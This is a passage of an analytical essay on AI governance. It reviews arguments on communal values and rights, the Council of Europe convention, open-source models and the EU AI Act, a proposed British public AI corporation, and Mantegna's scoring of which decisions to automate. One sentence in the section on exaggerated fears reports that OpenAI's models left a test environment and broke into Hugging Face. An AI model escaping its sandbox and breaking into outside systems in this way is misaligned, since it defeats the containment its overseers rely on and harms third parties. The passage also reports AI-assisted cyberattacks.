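Gwagwa grants that communal values have downsides, but replies that they give Africans meaning and help them resist domination from outside. These benefits do not protect people whose own government or community is the threat. A government that wants to watch its critics can appeal to harmony and the common good, and the critics will then need the individual right to privacy that Gwagwa associates with Europe. Individual rights would also be useful where biometric technology worsens ethnic tensions, a risk he himself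 warns about. He never names the downsides of communal values, so it is unclear how he would weigh them.

### A common framework or another imposition?

Gwagwa wants an internationally developed human rights framework for AI. Thomas Schneider believes the Council of Europe's convention, which he negotiated, is such a framework, though it is not yet in force. Any country that shares its principles may join. The convention also partly meets Gwagwa's objection, because a country with communal traditions would have some freedom in how it carried out its obligations. The drafting is harder to defend, because none of the ten non-European states that took part was African.

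In Mahrenbach's collection *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to which Gwagwa also contributed, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that good results are not enough to make AI rules legitimate. The people affected must also be able to take part as equals in making them, usually through elected bodies and the agencies to which those bodies delegate power. Erman and Furendal find the EU's rules legitimate by this test because the authority behind them ultimately comes from EU citizens.

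If a Kenyan company follows the AI Act to keep its European customers, it obeys rules that Africans had no part in making, so the test supports Gwagwa here. The convention does better because it binds only countries that choose to join, though an African state would still be joining on terms that others had written. "Imposition" is therefore too strong a word for the convention, but Schneider's "common framework" remains mostly an ambition while no African state has signed.

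### What governments have chosen

So far, Europe's rules have spread less than Gwagwa feared. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the Brussels Effect had yet to appear in AI. The EU has few leading AI companies and makes few chips, so critics say it regulates an industry in which it has little at stake. Many countries that might have copied its rules have moved away from strict regulation, turned to other regional bodies, or pursued direct deals with the US and China.

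The same paper finds that many governments in the Global South give access to computing power, training data and infrastructure priority over writing their own rules. It names no countries, so the claim is hard to check. If the claim is right, it weakens Gwagwa's case against Europe but strengthens his warning about dependence on the US and China, because these governments need technology from both. It also suggests that African governments may prefer useful foreign AI now to better rules later, a difficulty Gwagwa does not discuss.

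African governments have made some AI policy, however. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024, a month after the essays appeared. The strategy puts African development first but does not bind member states. Azime and colleagues count 12 African countries with a national AI policy, among them Egypt, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. The count is probably too low, because it treats Kenya's policy as a draft, and Kenya published a national strategy in March 2025. In a small survey by the same researchers, most participants did not know of any AI strategy, investment or regulation by their government.

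In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the first summit held in the Global South in a series that began in Britain in 2023. Location can affect who attends. Siminyu writes that African attendance at a leading machine learning conference rose by more than 1,000 per cent when it met in Kigali in 2023, its first time in Africa. But the New Delhi summit produced no binding rules, and a month later Wilkinson and colleagues still thought that better-designed summits could not resolve the deadlock between the main AI powers.

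## Who should build AI, and which decisions should it make?

Governments that cannot agree on common rules can still choose which AI to fund, which to buy and which decisions to leave to people. Alek Tarkowski, Brandon Jackson and Micaela Mantegna write about these choices in the collection by Krasodomski and colleagues.

### Tarkowski on open-source AI

AI is open-source when its code, weights and information about its training data are public, so that others can study, change and build on it. With an open-weight model, only the weights are sure to be public. People can run and adapt it on their own computers, but they may never learn how it was trained. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet.

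Tarkowski writes that AI research used to be open. Google and Facebook published the programming tools that most researchers still use, and Google engineers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies later began to withhold their work. OpenAI initially held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, citing possible misuse, and later released GPT-4 without basic documentation. The French company Mistral started as an open-source laboratory in 2023 but within a year was keeping its best model closed.

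He wrongly dates OpenAI's launch to 2017. OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. The announcement on the company's website calls for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as possible", but the copy Conn (2015) posted the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*, says "as is possible safely". Safety was therefore probably a reservation from the start, not only a later excuse for secrecy.

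Companies usually defend closed models on grounds of safety. Tarkowski replies that this overlooks the danger that a few firms will control a technology on which schools, councils and small businesses depend. He thinks licensing developers would increase that danger, because large firms could meet the conditions most easily, and that only wider access to the technology can reduce it. Training a new model is very expensive, but adapting an existing one is often cheap, so smaller organisations can compete if somebody releases a good model for them to start from.

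The word "only" is too strong, since competition law can also restrain a dominant firm. Open models also leave part of the problem unsolved. Tarkowski partly admits this when he notes that customers of AI services indirectly pay an even smaller group of cloud companies for computing power. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper for its favourable view of openness in the short and medium term, but omits Bostrom's central worry that openness could intensify a race in which developers neglect safety.

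Tarkowski's main example is BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience consortium released in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers worked on it. It handles 46 languages, and its code and training datasets are open to inspection. BigScience trained it on a French public supercomputer, which makes it an example of the public investment he wants. He calls it comparable to GPT-3, but GPT-3 was already two years old when BLOOM was released. BLOOM's licence also forbids certain harmful uses, so it isn't open source under the strictest definitions.

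Tarkowski recommends three policies. First, regulation should be proportionate, so that it does not overburden small developers, and could borrow the documentation practices of open-source projects. Second, rules on training data should let people reuse public material while allowing owners to opt out, and perhaps a levy on AI profits should help pay for new writing and art. Third, governments should spend more on public computing power, datasets and research.

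### Open models in 2026

Tarkowski was right that the move towards closed models could be reversed. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The best open-weight models now come from China. Amazon released the open-weight Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still ahead on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

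However, these models were released by large companies rather than consortia like BigScience. The companies can stop releasing models openly whenever it no longer suits their business, although they cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Competition has increased, as Tarkowski hoped, but the public has less control than he wanted.

His first policy has partly become law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to firms that build on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

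The Act's definition of open source is looser than Tarkowski's about data, since a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but not the training data. It is stricter about the licence, which must let anyone use, change and share the model. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a licence for research only would not qualify, nor would one that requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have had such a threshold, at 700 million monthly users. In his essay Tarkowski praises the Act's rules on training data, but in a footnote he cites his own article, whose title calls them a failure.

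The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider can contest this with the Commission. BLOOM took about one twenty-fifth of that, according to the usual estimate, which multiplies the number of weights by the amount of training text and then by six. Firms that adapt another firm's model rarely take on a provider's full duties, because the Commission counts them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. This rule protects the cheap adaptation that Tarkowski's argument depends on.

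Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by inspecting models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

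### Were the fears exaggerated?

Tarkowski says little about the main drawback of open models. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its closed model, but nobody can cut off someone who has downloaded an open model's weights to their own computer.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to AI services (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency did not say how much each contributed, so it is unclear how many attacks a ban on open models would have prevented. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. Open models can help defenders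 too. An earlier NCSC assessment expected them to make it easier to build tools for both sides, though the agency's David Chismon has since warned that attackers will probably gain more in the short term.

Tarkowski described most fears about AI as "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated". That no longer holds for hacking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

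Benifei's complaint also supports Tarkowski's argument, because the danger arose inside a company with closed models and outsiders had to rely on that company to tell them about it. Fears of human extinction, by contrast, are forecasts that no incident so far can confirm or refute. Tarkowski could have made his argument without dismissing any of these fears, because concentrated power and dangerous models can both be real problems. The EU's threshold is one attempt to deal with both.

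### Jackson on a British AI Corporation

Jackson would go further than funding open research and have the state own an AI developer. His British AI Corporation, or BAIC, would be a public option, a publicly owned service offered alongside private ones. He argues that AI will raise productivity only if people trust it enough to use it widely. In a YouGov poll from November 2023, 18 per cent of Britons trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly and 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly.

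Jackson's model is the BBC. In the early 1920s, British officials wanted the new radio industry to grow but disliked the commercial broadcasting they saw in the US. The BBC, founded in 1922, took a share of the income from each radio set sold, so it had to make programmes that people wanted to hear. He wants to copy both the BBC's public mission and this financial incentive.

His corporation's charter would commit it to building AI that strengthens fairness, honesty and creativity. After an initial public investment, most of its money would come from people using its products. It would compete for government contracts, pay museums and other cultural institutions for data instead of taking it from the web, and help customers switch between AI suppliers. It could favour tools that assist workers over tools that replace them, and raise the price of a harmful function or switch it off.

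The BBC's history matches the BAIC proposal less closely than Jackson suggests. The BBC of 1922 was a private company owned by radio manufacturers, and it became a public corporation only in 1927. It also received part of a licence fee from the beginning, which listeners had to pay by law and which soon replaced its income from radio sets. It had no domestic competitor in television until 1955. The BAIC would have neither a compulsory fee nor a monopoly, and its customers could go to OpenAI or Google instead.

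Costs also differ, because a radio programme costs the same to broadcast whether a thousand people listen or a million, while an AI company pays for computing every time somebody asks a question. Funding from use also works against the charter. It gives the corporation a reason to keep people using its products, which is the kind of pressure Jackson wants to escape, and the corporation would lose money on every function it switched off for the sake of fairness.

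Public ownership may not earn trust either. Jackson attributes the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software from Fujitsu led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers, to outsourcing. But the state owned the Post Office, which brought many of those prosecutions. The charter would therefore need outside checks on the corporation's managers, but Jackson mentions public input and scrutiny only in general terms.

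### What £250 million buys

Jackson explains in a footnote that his £250 million would pay 500 people an average of £100,000 a year for five years. Salaries would use all of this money, leaving nothing for pensions, offices, computing or data from museums. Employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, would add about £36 million at current rates. For comparison, one contract that Jackson criticises, for a National Health Service data platform built by a group led by the American company Palantir, was worth up to £330 million.

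He plans to reduce costs through preferential access to public computers. The Bristol supercomputer he cites cost £225 million, nearly as much as his whole corporation. With priority there for some months, the BAIC could probably train a model similar to Apertus, a language model released in September 2025 by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights. Its developers trained it on a public supercomputer using about 4,000 chips, and the Bristol machine has about 5,400 of the same type.

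Apertus comes close to what Tarkowski asks for. Its makers published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, and left out websites whose owners had opted out. By the same rule of thumb as for BLOOM, its training took about 60 per cent of the computation that the EU sets as its threshold for systemic risk. But Apertus is competitive only with other fully open models, not with the best commercial ones, and as a research project it does not depend on revenue from users.

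The BAIC would need more than a share of a research computer. It would need enough computing power to answer the public's questions day and night, and a new model whenever competitors improved theirs. The largest cloud companies, with estimated capital spending of $527 billion in 2026, would spend Jackson's £250 million in less than six hours. That sum could pay for a good public laboratory or a few specialised services, such as tools for courts or schools built on open-weight models, but not for a general rival to ChatGPT.

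Britain has put more money than this into AI, but not into Jackson's design. In 2025 the government announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to work with and invest in AI companies, and it is expanding public computing. Taxpayers may gain from the investments, but Jackson's point about control still holds because private owners will decide what most of these companies build.

### Mantegna on what to automate

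A public owner would still have to decide where to use AI. Mantegna argues that there are some problems we should not solve with automation now, and perhaps not ever. Models trained on past data tend to repeat past injustices, as early recruitment systems did when they marked down women applying for jobs that men had usually held. Generative AI also produces falsehoods in a confident tone, which people are inclined to believe.

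Her test scores a decision as low, medium or high on three factors. Complexity is how much the decision requires values or an understanding of context. Impact covers how serious the harm could be, whether anyone could undo or compensate for it, and why one group should suffer it and not another. The third factor is how much the people affected need a reason that somebody can trace and explain. Together, the scores lead to one of three outcomes. Green means automating the decision, yellow means adding human oversight or a means of appeal, and red means never using AI.

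Mantegna scores a film recommendation low on every criterion, since the worst result is a few wasted minutes and nobody needs a justification. A court verdict scores high on all of them because the judge has to weigh facts, law and values, the result can change a life, and the defendant is entitled to reasons.

| Decision | Complexity | Impact | Need for explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
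| Film recommendation | Low | Low | Low | Automate |
| Court verdict | High | High | High | Never use AI |
| Breast cancer screening | Medium | High | Medium | Unclear |

Three factors with three levels each give 27 combinations, and her examples settle two of them. She writes that the scores should be "combined" but doesn't explain how to combine them when they differ, as they usually will.

Whether the outcome is based on the highest score or the average matters for breast cancer screening. Reading a breast X-ray takes training but few value judgments, so its complexity seems medium. The impact is high, because a missed cancer can kill. The need for explanation is perhaps medium too, because a woman called back will want a reason, but further tests will soon give her a better one than the scan could. Using the highest score makes the outcome red, which means hospitals should never use AI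 for screening, while using the average makes it yellow.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported on a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. AI rated the risk in each scan, and that rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with no more false alarms than screening by two radiologists without AI, which detected 73.8 per cent. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results had shown a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

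The trial supports a yellow rating for screening. It provides no evidence about a green rating, because radiologists still read every scan. It also exposes a gap in the matrix. Mantegna says that users should weigh potential gains as well as harms and compare AI with other solutions, but none of her three factors measures gains or how well people do the job without AI. A hospital could therefore follow her scoring exactly without noticing that its current method misses more cancers than AI-supported screening would.

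Another difficulty is that "a court verdict" covers many tasks. Transcribing a hearing or finding earlier cases might well be green or yellow, even if deciding guilt is red. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between tasks, and it treats AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk but does not ban it.

### The one-second rule

Mantegna judges complexity by a rule that the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed in 2016. Under this rule, a task suits automation if a normal person could do it with less than a second of thought. She calls the rule old but still applicable. It fit the AI of 2016 well, which could recognise a cat in a photograph but could not plan or reason at length.

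AI has since gone far beyond it. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to a day, and it got 49 of the final answers right. Anyone who still applied the rule would badly underestimate what AI can do, but dropping it and keeping the rest of the complexity score might lead to the opposite mistake of treating each improvement in AI as a reason to hand over another decision.

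Mantegna's questions about harm and appeal don't have this weakness, because they concern the people affected and not the machine. Suppose an AI system predicted reoffending better than any parole board. A prisoner it wrongly kept in jail would still lose months of life that nobody could give back. The prisoner would also still need to know the reason for the decision, to challenge it before someone with the power to change it, and to hold somebody responsible. Better AI makes such errors rarer, but it doesn't meet those needs.

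Her second step is a list of eight questions about AI's effects on society, including whether people know they are dealing with AI and whether they can refuse it without being penalised. She mentions American airports that let passengers decline facial recognition, although many may fear that asking will cause trouble with security.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, as 高 reports. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including requirements for human oversight. These will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
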